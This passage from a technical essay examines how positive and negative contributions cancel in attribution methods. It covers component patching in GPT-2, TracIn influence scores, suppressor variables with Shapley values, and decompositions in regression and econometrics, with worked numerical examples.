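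Chen and colleagues found components that behave like P in GPT-2 small. They compared a task in which the model has to complete a sentence with the right name against matched prompts without the task. For each component, they measured how often their method selected it as an input to the heads that earlier researchers had identified. Among components that those researchers had also identified, removing the task lowered this rate by 30 to 70 percentage points in layers 2 to 6 but barely changed it in layer 0. Layer-0 components received high credit with or without the task, much as a constant would.

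The comparison worked less well in layers 7 and 8, where the rate for the identified components fell by only about 15 points. The rate for other strongly credited components fell by up to 19 points in some layers. A matched prompt can therefore expose a constant contribution, but it doesn't always separate the components that matter from those that don't.

Absolute averages have a drawback even with AtP, because random errors no longer cancel out. If a component has no effect but its estimates are off by +0.5 or −0.5 at random, the signed average shrinks towards zero as the analyst adds prompts, while the absolute average stays at 0.5. This is acceptable in Kramár and colleagues' workflow, where a patching run will show that the component has no effect.

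Patching would also reject R if importance were defined as average effect, because R's average effect is zero. An analyst who wants to keep such components has to take absolute values of the measured effects, as well as the estimates, before averaging. Medical researchers face the same choice when a treatment helps some patients and harms others.

### Training examples that push in opposite directions

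An analyst can also divide credit for a prediction among the examples the model learned from. TracIn, a common method, uses copies of the model saved during training. For each copy c, it compares the gradient of the loss on a training example x with the gradient of the loss on a test example x′:

Influence(x, x′) = Σ_c η_c · ∇ℓ_c(x) · ∇ℓ_c(x′)

Here ℓ_c is the loss of copy c and η_c is the learning rate at that point. The score is positive if a training step on x would also reduce the loss on x′. Computing the score with all the weights of a large model is impractical, so researchers often use only those in the last layer.

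Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) argued in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* that the last layer is a poor choice for computing influence scores because of cancellation. If half of the training examples push a weight up and the other half push it down equally hard, the weight doesn't move, but each example still has a large gradient for that weight and therefore a large influence score.

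They measure this with a version of the cancellation ratio for a group of weights W:

C(W) = Σ_c Σᵢ η_c ||∂ℓᵢ/∂W_c|| / Σ_c ||W_c₊₁ − W_c||

The numerator is the sum of the gradient sizes from all the training examples, and the denominator is the sum of the distances the weights moved between saved copies.

Their first test used a small convolutional network that sorts news articles by topic. Only 102 of its 21,222 parameters outside the word embeddings were biases, which are constants added to a layer's output. The cancellation ratio was 16,789 for the biases and 2,555 for the weights. (Dividing the gradient totals and weight changes that the paper reports gives values about 50 times higher in both cases, but the comparison is the same.)

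To test the influence scores, Yeh and colleagues removed the highest-scoring training examples and retrained the network. Removing examples that supposedly helped a prediction should lower the output for the correct class, and removing those that supposedly harmed it should raise that output. With the biases included, the average changes were −0.036 and +0.011. Without the biases they were −0.065 and +0.046, so leaving out 102 parameters made the scores considerably better. (The text of the paper swaps the names of these two measures, but its table has them in this order.)

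They then compared layers, with the biases left out.

| Weights used | Cancellation ratio | Change after removing helpful examples | Change after removing harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer (embeddings) | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

The two layers with less cancellation gave better scores, but the comparison covers only four layers in one small network. The first layer also beat the full set of weights on only one of the two measures. Yeh and colleagues then tested a version of TracIn based on word embeddings with transformers on three text classification tasks, and report that it did 4 to 10 times as well as existing methods in the deletion test. They warn that their finding about the last layer may not apply to models that generate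 text or to models in which only the last layer is fine-tuned.

Their explanation for the pattern is less convincing than the deletion results. They say that later layers contain logic that many examples share, and show that the average cosine between different examples' gradients rises from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last. But gradients that point the same way add up instead of cancelling. For many gradients of equal length with an average cosine of ρ, the ratio at a single moment would be about 1/√ρ, or about 5 for the first layer and 2 for the last, which is the reverse of the measured order. The mismatch may be because they measured the cosines on test examples, while training pushes the sum of the training examples' gradients towards zero.

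### A dispute over which layers to use

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested the argument on larger models and a different task. They added errors to eight standard language datasets and fine-tuned models on them. They then scored the training examples using one group of layers at a time, removed the 30% with the lowest influence and retrained. If the scores are good, this should remove the errors and raise test accuracy. They repeated each configuration with ten random seeds.

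They confirmed that cancellation is lowest in the embeddings, but the embeddings were usually not the best layer to use. (The layers here are numbered from zero. DataInf is an influence method that, unlike TracIn, also takes account of the curvature of the loss.)

| Model | Ratio, embeddings | Ratio, attention layers | Ratio, classification head | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 2.2 | 8.5–10.5 | 8.5 | DataInf on layers 18–23 |
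| Llama-3.2 1B | 2.9 | 4.0–8.4 | 3.1 | None better than random removal |
| Mistral 7B | 3.5 | 15.6–17.7 | 20.5 | DataInf on layers 8–15 |

Across models and influence methods, the correlation between the cancellation ratio and final accuracy ranged from −0.4 to 0.3. If Yeh and colleagues' argument is right, it should be clearly negative. The strongest negative correlations came from RoBERTa-Large, the oldest of these models, and from the embedding-based versions of TracIn. The embeddings were also the best layer to use for ordinary TracIn on RoBERTa-Large. Yeh and colleagues' conclusion is therefore best supported for a model and method close to the ones they studied.

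Vitel and Chhabra also prove that weights with extreme cancellation can improve influence scores. For example, suppose a correctly labelled example and a mislabelled one both have a gradient of +1 for weight θ, while for weight ω the correct example has a gradient of +1 and the mislabelled one −1. The cancellation ratio is 1 for θ and infinite for ω. If a test example has a gradient of +1 for both weights, θ gives the two training examples the same influence, while ω gives one +1 and the other −1, so only ω helps identify the wrong label.

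The theorem shows only that such a test example exists, not how often cancellation helps. But it reveals a basic weakness in using the ratio to choose layers. The ratio is high whether gradients oppose each other because the examples push a weight back and forth to no purpose or because some of the examples are wrong. In the second case, the opposition is what the analyst is looking for.

A ratio for a whole layer is also a total, so it hides differences between individual parameters. In Mistral 7B's embeddings, the average ratio was 3.5 and the median for a single parameter was 1.1, but some parameters had an infinite ratio.

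The reply's experiment differs from the original, however. Yeh and colleagues removed examples that mattered to one prediction and looked at that prediction, using a ratio that covered the whole of training. Vitel and Chhabra removed nearly a third of the data, looked at accuracy on a whole task, and calculated the ratio from a single saved copy of the model. Their results are strong evidence against using the ratio to choose layers for cleaning a dataset, but weaker evidence about whether it helps explain a single prediction.

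In both papers, the last layer does badly, at least when the analyst averages influence over many validation examples. Vitel and Chhabra replaced that average with a vote. Each validation example that the model gets right gives k votes to the training example with the lowest influence, k − 1 to the next lowest, and so on down to zero. With voting, TracIn on the classification head rose from 12th to 1st among the configurations they compared on Mistral 7B, and from 10th to 2nd on RoBERTa-Large.

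Much of the last layer's poor performance therefore came from how the researchers combined its scores. Averaging lets positive and negative influences cancel and a few very large scores outweigh all the others. Voting limits both problems. The very large scores may be the more important problem here, since voting improved TracIn and DataInf on Mistral 7B but worsened a third method that already divides out the lengths of the gradients. Voting also leaves out validation examples that the model gets wrong, which could account for some of the improvement.

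As an alternative to the cancellation ratio, Vitel and Chhabra propose the share of mislabelled examples that the scores mark for removal. With voting, this measure's correlation with final accuracy was 0.8 or 0.9 for TracIn and DataInf on RoBERTa-Large and Mistral 7B, and about 0.6 on Llama-3.2 1B. Calculating it requires knowing which labels are wrong, so an analyst with an ordinary dataset would first have to deliberately mislabel some examples.

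## Input features that help only by cancelling noise in another

Analysts also divide the credit for a prediction among the model's input features, such as the pixels of an image or the measurements in a patient's record. Cancellation between features can start in the data. If two features share the same noise, a model can use one only to subtract that noise from the other. An attribution method may then give large credit to a feature that, by itself, carries no information about the quantity the model predicts.

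A feature that helps only by cancelling noise in another is called a suppressor variable, a term from psychological testing. Suppose an employer uses a written test of mechanical knowledge to predict how well applicants will repair engines. The scores depend partly on reading speed, which has nothing to do with repairing engines. A separate reading test can't predict who will be a good mechanic, but subtracting part of the reading score from the mechanical score gives a better prediction than the mechanical score alone.

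Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, cite 1941 work on suppressors by Horst and colleagues and Conger's revised definition from 1974. They point out that the definitions in this literature partly contradict each other, and that some make sense only for linear models. Their own definition allows a suppressor to carry some information about the target, though the problem for attribution is clearest when it carries none.

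### A feature that contains only noise

Let the target z and the noise d be independent Gaussian variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The model receives two features:

x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

The best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which equals z exactly. Yet x₂ is independent of z.

| Features available | Best prediction of z | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature 1 | x₁ / 2 | 0.5 |
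| Both | x₁ − x₂ | 0 |

Feature 2 is worthless alone, but it removes all the error that remains once the model has feature 1.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a clinical case with the same structure. A biological marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, while the disease is equally common in both. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A clinician who sees the model give weight to sex may wrongly conclude that sex is related to the disease.

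### Two versions of the Shapley value

A popular way to divide credit among features is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages those changes over all possible orders. With two features there are two orders, so the credit for feature 2 is

φ₂ = ½ [v(2) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1 and 2) − v(1)]

where v is the expected output when only the listed features are known. Take an input with z = 1 and d = 2, so x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2 and the output is 1.

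To compute v, the analyst must assume a value for the unknown feature. One version of the method uses the feature's average over all inputs, which breaks the correlation between the features. The other uses its average over inputs with the same value of the known feature. For example, if x₁ = 3, z and d are equally likely sources of the 3, so the expected value of x₂ is 1.5.

| Known features | v with the correlation broken | v with the correlation respected |
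|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Feature 2 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With the correlation broken, the credits are

φ₁ = ½ (3 − 0) + ½ (1 − (−2)) = 3

φ₂ = ½ (−2 − 0) + ½ (1 − 3) = −2

With the correlation respected, they are

φ₁ = ½ (1.5 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = 1.25

φ₂ = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1.5) = −0.25

Both pairs add up to the output of 1, but the cancellation ratio is 5 for the first pair and 1.5 for the second.

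Accounting for the correlation reduces feature 2's credit but doesn't eliminate it. Someone who knows only feature 1 would expect an output of 1.5. Learning that the noise was 2, rather than the expected 1.5, lowers this to 1, and feature 2 receives half of the change. For any input, this version gives feature 2 a credit of (z − d)/4, which varies with the target even though feature 2 doesn't.

Averaging over many inputs doesn't solve the problem either. The average size of feature 2's credit is 71% of feature 1's if the analyst breaks the correlation between the features and 45% if the analyst preserves it.

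### Multiplying the weights by the covariance

The weights of the best model are 1 and −1, which suggests that the two features matter equally. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, proposed a correction for linear models, which multiplies the weights w by the covariance matrix of the features, Σ:

a = Σw

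In the example, feature 1 has a variance of 2, feature 2 has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The corrected weights are

a₁ = 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

a₂ = 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

(The full formula also divides by the variance of the model's output, which is 1 here.)

The correction works because each entry of Σw is the covariance between one feature and the model's output, whereas the original weights describe how to compute the output from the features. Feature 2 doesn't covary with the output, so its corrected weight is zero.

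Whether an analyst needs the original or the corrected weights depends on the purpose. A device that only has to decode brain signals needs the original weights. The paper's abstract gives the example of a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue, who needs to know where a mental function originates, and for this the corrected weights are the better guide.

It is easy to confuse the features a model uses with the features that carry the signal. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* describes using the correction to find which areas of the cortex contributed to a speech decoder's decisions. But an area that the decoder used only to subtract noise would get a corrected weight of zero, even though it contributed to those decisions.

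### Which methods credit the noise

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives mathematically what common attribution methods do in a similar example. In that example, the target is either −1 or 1, and the noise in the two features can vary in how strongly it is correlated. The table applies several of the methods to the z-and-d example, using z = 1 and d = 2 for methods that need a particular input.

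| Method | What it measures | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight or gradient | Change in output per unit of the feature | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley value, correlation broken | Average change in expected output | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley value, correlation respected | Average change in expected output | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Permutation importance | Rise in squared error after shuffling the feature's values | 4 | 2 |
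| Marginal plot | Average output among inputs with this value | 1.5 | 0 |
| FIRM | How much that average varies (standard deviation) | 0.71 | 0 |
| Covariance correction | Covariance of the feature with the output | 1 | 0 |

The suppressor also provably gets credit from LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, and from integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input.

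Counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest input change that would alter the decision, also involve the suppressor. In the z-and-d example, the smallest change that brings the output to zero lowers feature 1 by 0.5 and raises feature 2 by 0.5, although neither adjustment would affect the real target.

Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't reliably exclude suppressors. If feature 2 recorded d/2 instead of d, the best model would be x₁ − 2x₂, and the suppressor would have twice the weight of the informative feature.

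Wilming and colleagues say those methods give zero scores because they use correlations in the training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because one version of the Shapley value also uses them and still credits feature 2. The methods in the table that give it zero all relate one feature at a time to the model's output. A method gives feature 2 credit once it measures what that feature adds to feature 1.

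The experiment in *Scrutinizing XAI* supports the same conclusion. Wilming and colleagues generated 64-pixel images with a signal in the upper left and lower left and a strong noise pattern in the upper left and upper right. The upper right therefore contained no information about the class, but a model could use it to cancel the noise in the upper left. They trained linear classifiers on 100 datasets of these images and scored each attribution method by how well it ranked informative pixels above uninformative ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

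When the signal was strong enough for near-perfect classification, the covariance correction and FIRM scored close to perfect, as did PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend the correction to neural networks. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, and permutation importance gave the noise-only corner more credit than the signal-only corner. A version of Shapley values that accounts for correlations between features did moderately well, which is consistent with the smaller credit of −0.25 in the worked example.

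### Whether crediting the noise is a mistake

These results count as failures only if importance means association with the target. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that the field rarely defines importance. The developers of LIME, for example, never specified which features a correct explanation would highlight, so the algorithm itself served as the definition. As a minimum requirement, they propose the statistical association property, under which a method may give non-zero credit only to features associated with the target.

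The usual checks can't replace a definition. Many researchers test an explanation by removing the features with high credit and seeing whether the model gets worse. Removing feature 2 from the input does make the model worse, so an explanation that gives it credit would pass this test.

A defender of Shapley values could reply that the test is right, because the model does use feature 2. If the instrument that measures feature 2 fails and returns zero, the output for the example input rises from 1 to 3. A method that gives feature 2 no credit would mislead an engineer deciding which instruments to maintain.

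The critics accept much of this. Wilming and colleagues distinguish features that influence the model from features associated with the target, and put the suppressor only in the first group. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who wants to delete unused features needs to know which ones the model uses. The −2 is therefore correct, but it is a mistake to conclude from it that feature 2 predicts the target.

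Methods that give the suppressor a score of zero can make the opposite mistake, crediting a feature the model ignores. Suppose the data also contain feature 3, an exact copy of feature 1, and the model gives it a weight of zero. The covariance correction still gives feature 3 a score of 1, the same as feature 1. This violates a common requirement that a feature should get no credit if the model's output doesn't depend on it. Wilming and colleagues note that Janzing and colleagues argued in 2020 for the version of the Shapley value that breaks correlations. That version meets this requirement, since changing feature 3 never changes the output.

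The experiment with 64-pixel images can't penalise this opposite mistake. An analyst could score almost perfectly by computing each pixel's covariance with the correct label, without looking at the model. PatternNet and PatternAttribution may have benefited from this, because their maps for a single image closely matched their average maps and barely resembled the image. The experiment is strong evidence about which methods find informative features but weak evidence about which ones describe the model.

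Confusing the two questions can do harm when the suppressor is a protected attribute such as race or sex. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may give weight to such an attribute to remove its influence. In the example, let x₁ be a test score, z the applicant's ability, and d a bias in the test that depends on the attribute, which x₂ records. The model's output is z, which is independent of the attribute. If a regulator sees the large credit for x₂ and has that feature removed, the retrained model's decisions will depend on the attribute, because the model will predict x₁/2, which has a correlation of 0.71 with the attribute.

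"What the model uses" can mean two things. If d rises by 1 in the real world, both features rise by 1 and the output stays the same, but if someone raises only the number entered for feature 2 by 1, the output falls by 1. Haufe and colleagues use a similar example to question whether a model "uses" such a feature. A broken instrument changes only the entered number, so for the engineer the model clearly does use feature 2.

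### Features that matter only in combination

The statistical association property also has a weakness as a general requirement. Suppose two independent features each take the values −1 and 1 with equal probability, and the target is their product. Neither feature is associated with the target on its own, but together they determine it exactly. The property would forbid giving credit to either. Martin and Haufe make this objection to judging features one at a time. (Their example uses the values 0 and 1, for which each feature does have an association with the target.)

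They therefore use causal knowledge to separate suppressors from features that work in combination. In their main example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the reading. The size of one breakfast isn't associated with having diabetes, but a large breakfast accounts for a high reading that would otherwise suggest the disease. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast negative credit, and a careless reader might conclude that it protects against diabetes.

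The cc-Shapley method changes how the other features enter the calculation. When it measures what breakfast adds to the glucose reading, it treats the reading as set by an experimenter rather than observed by a doctor. A reading set by an experimenter carries no information about diabetes or breakfast, so breakfast gets zero credit.

In the z-and-d example, cc-Shapley gives credits of 1.25 and 0 if feature 2 causes the noise in feature 1. These don't add up to the output of 1, because the method drops the −0.25 without reassigning it. The credits describe each feature's relation to the target, but they don't divide the prediction among the features. The method also requires a causal diagram, which analysts often don't have. In its basic form, the number of models to fit grows rapidly with the number of features.

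### Extending the correction to nonlinear models

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the covariance correction without a causal diagram. Its method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model around one input, as LIME does. It then corrects the model's weights using the covariance of the training data, and counts data near that input more heavily.

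They prove that PatternLocal gives a suppressor zero credit in a small nonlinear example. But the proof assumes that the features have the same covariances near the input as in the whole dataset, which isn't true in a small neighbourhood. In the z-and-d example, suppose the weight given to other data falls off with distance as a Gaussian with standard deviation h. The credits then have the ratio

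a₂ / a₁ = −1 / (1 + h²)

The ratio is −0.1 for h = 3 and −0.5 for h = 1, and it approaches the original −1 as the neighbourhood shrinks. An analyst therefore has to choose between removing the suppressor and describing how the model behaves near one input.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images in which a model has to recognise simple block shapes against noise. *EXACT* (2024), which describes a platform for such tests, explains that smoothing the noise creates suppressors, because background pixels become correlated with pixels in the shape. PatternLocal did much better than the other attribution methods on the nonlinear tasks. But when the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was smoothed, it did no better than simple edge-detection filters, which ignore the model.

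The comparison may also overstate how well all of the attribution methods perform. The researchers chose each method's settings by comparing its explanations with the known correct ones on separate images. Nobody knows the correct explanations for real data, so an analyst couldn't choose the size of the neighbourhood this way.

Not all credit given to uninformative features comes from suppression. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained models to tell cats from dogs in three settings. A faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first setting, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. If attribution reflected what the models had learned, the watermark should have received the most credit in the first setting and little in the third.

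The training setting explained at most 3% of the variation in the watermark's credit, while its presence in the test image explained more than 45%. Models that had never seen the watermark in training, and so can't have learned to subtract it, gave similar results. The attribution maps looked much like the output of an edge-detection filter. A bright, sharp-edged region can therefore receive high credit just because it stands out, so an analyst shouldn't assume that it is a suppressor.

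### How suppression differs from erasure

Suppressors and erasing components can produce similar scores. The credits of 3 and −2 for features 1 and 2 resemble the 3.0 and −2.7 for heads A and C in the two-head example. In each pair, the scores are large and opposite in sign, and they add up to a much smaller total.

Unlike head C, which responds to head A, feature 2 doesn't respond to feature 1. Setting feature 1 to zero leaves feature 2 at 2, so the output falls from 1 to −2, a drop of 3 that equals feature 1's attribution. Comparing direct and total effects reveals erasure, but it doesn't reveal suppression here because the two effects are equal. The evidence of suppression is the noise that the two features share in the data.

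The two cases also differ in what is cancelled. Head C cancels most of A's contribution, including anything useful in it, whereas feature 2 cancels only the noise in feature 1, so the small total that remains is the whole signal.

A correlation between scores can't show whether one component responds to another. The credits 3 and −2 are values of z + d and −d for one input, and across inputs these have a correlation of −0.71. That is close to the −0.702 between the early head in GELU-4L and the heads that erase its output, even though neither input feature in this example responds to the other.

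Components inside a network could also behave like suppressors. Suppose one attention head writes z + d, where d is noise, and another reads d directly from the text and writes −d. Their scores would oppose each other as strongly as in the feature example, but removing either head would leave the other's output unchanged.

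## Offsetting paths in econometric and clinical models

Erasure more closely resembles cases where a cause affects an outcome directly and also triggers something that counteracts that effect. For example, exercise burns energy but makes people hungry, and the extra food can undo much of the weight loss.

Statisticians call this inconsistent mediation. A mediator is a variable on a path from the cause to the outcome, as food is here. Mediation is inconsistent when the indirect effect through the mediator has the opposite sign to the direct effect. The total effect can then be near zero even when both effects are large, as with head A, which had a direct effect of 3.0 and a total effect of 0.3.

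### What a regression coefficient leaves out

Researchers in these fields usually estimate such effects with regression. Suppose they record how many hours people exercise each week and how many kilograms they lose. With exercise as the only predictor, its coefficient is 0.05, so each extra weekly hour is associated with 0.05 kg more weight loss. When they also control for food intake and everyday activity, the coefficient rises to 0.50.

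The omitted-variable formula shows where the difference comes from:

b_short = b_long + s₁g₁ + s₂g₂

Here b_short and b_long are the coefficients on exercise without and with the controls, gₖ is the coefficient on control k in the long regression, and sₖ is the slope from regressing control k on exercise alone. Suppose each extra hour of exercise goes with one more unit of food and one more unit of everyday activity, so both slopes are 1. A unit of food reduces the weight loss by 0.60 kg, and a unit of activity adds 0.15 kg. If b_long is 0.50, then b_short is 0.50 − 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.05.

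The formula is exact for least-squares regression, but it doesn't determine which coefficient a researcher should report. If exercise changes how much people eat and move, 0.05 is its total effect and the better guide for someone deciding whether to start exercising. If eating and everyday activity instead influence how much people exercise, the controls are confounders, and 0.50 is the better estimate of what an extra hour does. MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood (2000), in *Equivalence of the Mediation, Confounding and Suppression Effect*, point out that mediation and confounding are statistically identical and can be distinguished only on conceptual grounds. Researchers measure both, as well as suppression, by how much a coefficient changes when they add a third variable to the regression.

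In a network, an experimenter can test this by cutting the path between two components, but an economist or epidemiologist usually can't do that and has to assume that nothing unmeasured affects both a control and the outcome. If that assumption fails, 0.50 isn't the direct effect either.

### Claims of opposing paths in health data

*CRP and SAA1 Haplotypes Are Associated with Both C-Reactive Protein and Serum Amyloid A Levels* reports offsetting genetic effects on C-reactive protein (CRP), a blood protein that, like serum amyloid A (SAA), rises with inflammation. Variants of the SAA1 gene were associated with SAA levels, which had a strong positive relationship with CRP levels. Yet the variants' total effects on CRP ranged from −0.006 to 0.054, and none was statistically significant. Their direct effects on CRP were about as large as their effects through SAA and had the opposite sign.

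At face value, the gene raises CRP through SAA and lowers it by an equally strong second route. I think a simpler explanation is more likely. Suppose inflammation raises both proteins, while the gene affects only SAA:

SAA = inflammation + gene

CRP = inflammation

Then CRP = SAA − gene. As in the z-and-d example, the gene acts as a suppressor. A regression gives it a coefficient of −1, although it has no effect on CRP, because subtracting it removes the part of SAA unrelated to inflammation. The study also found the same pattern for SAA levels with a variant of the CRP gene. The simpler explanation predicts this, whereas the mediation reading would require each protein to raise the other.

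*The complex relationship between the digital divide, social capital, and mental health* makes a similar claim about older adults. Its comparisons of matched people and its fixed-effects models showed no significant total effect of the digital divide on mental health. The authors then fitted a path model and concluded that direct effects and indirect effects through social capital, such as trust in neighbours, counteract each other.

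| Direct path to depressive symptoms | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | −0.491 | 0.055 |
| Usage | −0.145 | 0.085 |
| Low motivation for access | −0.073 | 0.774 |
| High motivation for access | 0.192 | 0.397 |
| Trust in neighbours | −0.715 | < 0.001 |
| Relationship with children | −0.502 | < 0.001 |

The model gives good evidence that trust and family relationships are associated with fewer depressive symptoms. The evidence for offsetting is much less certain. Offsetting requires a direct effect that opposes the indirect one, and none of the four digital estimates differs significantly from zero at the 5% level. The null total effect doesn't strengthen the case for offsetting, since we would also see it if the digital divide had no effect on mental health.

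### Adding controls one at a time

When adding controls to a regression changes a coefficient, researchers often want to know which control is responsible. A common method is to add the controls one at a time and credit each with the change that follows. Gelbach (2016) objects in *When Do Covariates Matter?* that the credit depends on the order whenever the controls are correlated with each other.

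In the exercise example, suppose exercise has a variance of 1. Among people who exercise equally, food and everyday activity each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. With food as the only control, the coefficient on exercise is 0.575. With activity as the only control, it is 0.20. Each control's credit is the coefficient on exercise before that control is added minus the coefficient after.

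| Method | Credit to food | Credit to activity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food added first | −0.525 | +0.075 | −0.45 |
| Activity added first | −0.30 | −0.15 | −0.45 |
| Gelbach's decomposition | −0.60 | +0.15 | −0.45 |

The estimated effect of activity changes sign depending on whether activity enters the regression before or after food. More active people also eat more in this example, so if activity enters first, its estimated effect includes some of food's harmful effect.

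Gelbach avoids the problem by using the omitted-variable formula directly. The researcher fits the full regression once to get each gₖ, regresses each control on exercise alone to get each sₖ, and multiplies the two. The controls are not added in sequence, so the researcher does not have to choose an order.

The credits still depend on which controls are in the full regression, and they go to the last control on a path. Suppose education raises wages partly by getting people into better-paid occupations. If a researcher controls for both, the formula credits that part of the effect to occupation, because education's own coefficient no longer includes it. DLA likewise credits whichever component finally writes to the output.

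### Two job variables that nearly cancel

*How much do Covariates Matter?*, from the regression software package PyFixest, works through an example with real wage data. It uses 4,165 observations from the PSID, a US household survey, covering 1976 to 1982. Men's log wages were 0.474 higher than women's, so men earned about 61% more. Controlling for education, experience, occupation, industry, year and ethnicity reduced the gap to 0.410, so the controls accounted for 0.064 of it.

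Ethnicity accounted for 0.038 of that when it entered first but only 0.022 when it entered last, which is the difference between 59% and 34% of the explained gap. Gelbach's decomposition gives one set of numbers:

| Control | Contribution | Share of explained gap |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 0.0390 | 61% |
| Ethnicity | 0.0227 | 35% |
| Industry | 0.0182 | 28% |
| Occupation | −0.0165 | −26% |
| Education | 0.0006 | 1% |
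| Year | 0.0000 | 0% |

Men worked more often in the better-paid industry category but less often in white-collar jobs, which also paid more, so the contributions of industry and occupation to the pay gap offset each other. Taken separately, they rank third and fourth in size, not far behind ethnicity. Combined into a single "job" variable, they contribute only 0.0017, against 0.0624 for personal characteristics. An analyst who saw only the combined figure would conclude that the kind of work people did had almost nothing to do with the gap.

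The contributions within experience offset each other even more. The regression treats each year of experience as a separate category, and the 50 contributions include about +0.130 and −0.091. I wouldn't read much into these individual values, because their signs depend on which year serves as the baseline. Their sum doesn't depend on the baseline, so it is the right number to report for experience. Occupation and industry describe different things about a job, so their separate contributions are more informative than their sum.

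The documentation calls the coefficient without controls the "direct effect", which could mislead readers because it reverses the usage in mediation analysis. Several of its confidence intervals also exclude their own estimates (the estimate for ethnicity is 0.0227, but its interval is 0.0170 to 0.0200), so the intervals don't reliably show how uncertain the contributions are.

### When two groups have different coefficients

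The wage example assumes that a year of experience has the same effect on men's and women's wages. The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a standard tool for comparing groups, drops this assumption and fits a separate regression to each group. The explained part of the gap is the difference in the groups' average covariates multiplied by one group's coefficients. The analyst has to choose which group's coefficients to use.

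Suppose group H has two more years of experience on average than group K, and each year raises log wages by 0.10 in H but lowers them by 0.05 in K. With H's coefficient, experience explains +0.20 of the log-wage gap, and with K's it explains −0.10. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) reports that, across simulations with up to 100 covariates, changing the reference group reversed the sign of the explained part about half of the time.

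The 50% figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. The simulations draw each group's coefficients independently from a range centred on zero, so a coefficient is as likely to have opposite signs in the two groups as the same sign. Two groups in the same labour market usually have more similar coefficients, so reversals should be rarer. The simulations still show that an analyst should compute both versions before claiming that covariates explain a gap.

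*Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) extends this kind of decomposition to more flexible models by swapping one group's covariate distributions for the other's, one at a time. Here too, the order of the swaps can affect the results. The paper uses a fixed order and leaves averaging over orders to future work.

### Dividing explained variance

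Researchers already commonly average over orders when they divide explained variance, or R², the share of an outcome's variance that a regression predicts. Each predictor's share is the increase in R² when it enters the regression, averaged over all the orders in which the predictors can be added. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) traces this method to a 1980 textbook by Lindeman and colleagues, who in effect proposed Shapley values.

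Suppose predictor 1 alone explains 0.5 of the variance, predictor 2 alone explains 0, and the two together explain all of it, as in the z-and-d example. The shares are

φ₁ = ½ (0.5 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = 0.75

φ₂ = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.25

Wilming and colleagues conclude that Shapley values based on R² give a suppressor no credit. That can't be right under the definition used here, which gives the suppressor, predictor 2, half of the increase in R² from adding it to predictor 1.

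The 0.25 is the average of what predictor 2 explains alone, 0, and how much less the regression explains without it, 0.5. It is a reasonable summary of how much predictor 2 helps the fit, but it is misleading if read as the strength of predictor 2's own relationship with the outcome (0) or as the loss in fit from no longer measuring it (0.5).

The shares also can't show that any cancellation took place. Two uncorrelated predictors that explain 0.75 and 0.25 of the variance would have the same shares. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) notes that a variable with a coefficient of zero can have a positive share. If predictor 1 completely determines the outcome and predictor 2 has a correlation of 0.8 with predictor 1, predictor 2's share is ½ × 0.64 = 0.32, even though its coefficient in the full regression is zero.

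Other formulas involve different trade-offs. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (Coleman, 2022) compares the Shapley division with PMVD, a proportionate version that gives some orders of entry more weight than others. With two predictors, PMVD divides the total in proportion to what each adds when it enters last. The ignored predictor then gets nothing, but the suppressor's share rises to 0.33. Multiplying each coefficient by the predictor's covariance with the outcome gives the suppressor zero, as one might want, but it can produce negative shares. In the exercise example, everyday activity would get about −5% of the explained variance.

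I would report the R² of each predictor alone and of both together. The values 0.5, 0 and 1 make the suppressor obvious, and with two predictors they take up hardly more space than the shares. With ten predictors there are 1,023 combinations, so a summary is unavoidable.

### Whether to average over orders at all

Saarela and Karvanen (2026), in *Graph-based causal variance decompositions*, reject averaging over orders because they think that changing the order changes the question being answered. The exercise example supports this view. Together, exercise, food and everyday activity explain 0.295 units of variance in weight loss. Exercise accounts for 0.0025 of this (below 1%) if it enters first and 0.107 (36%) if it enters last.

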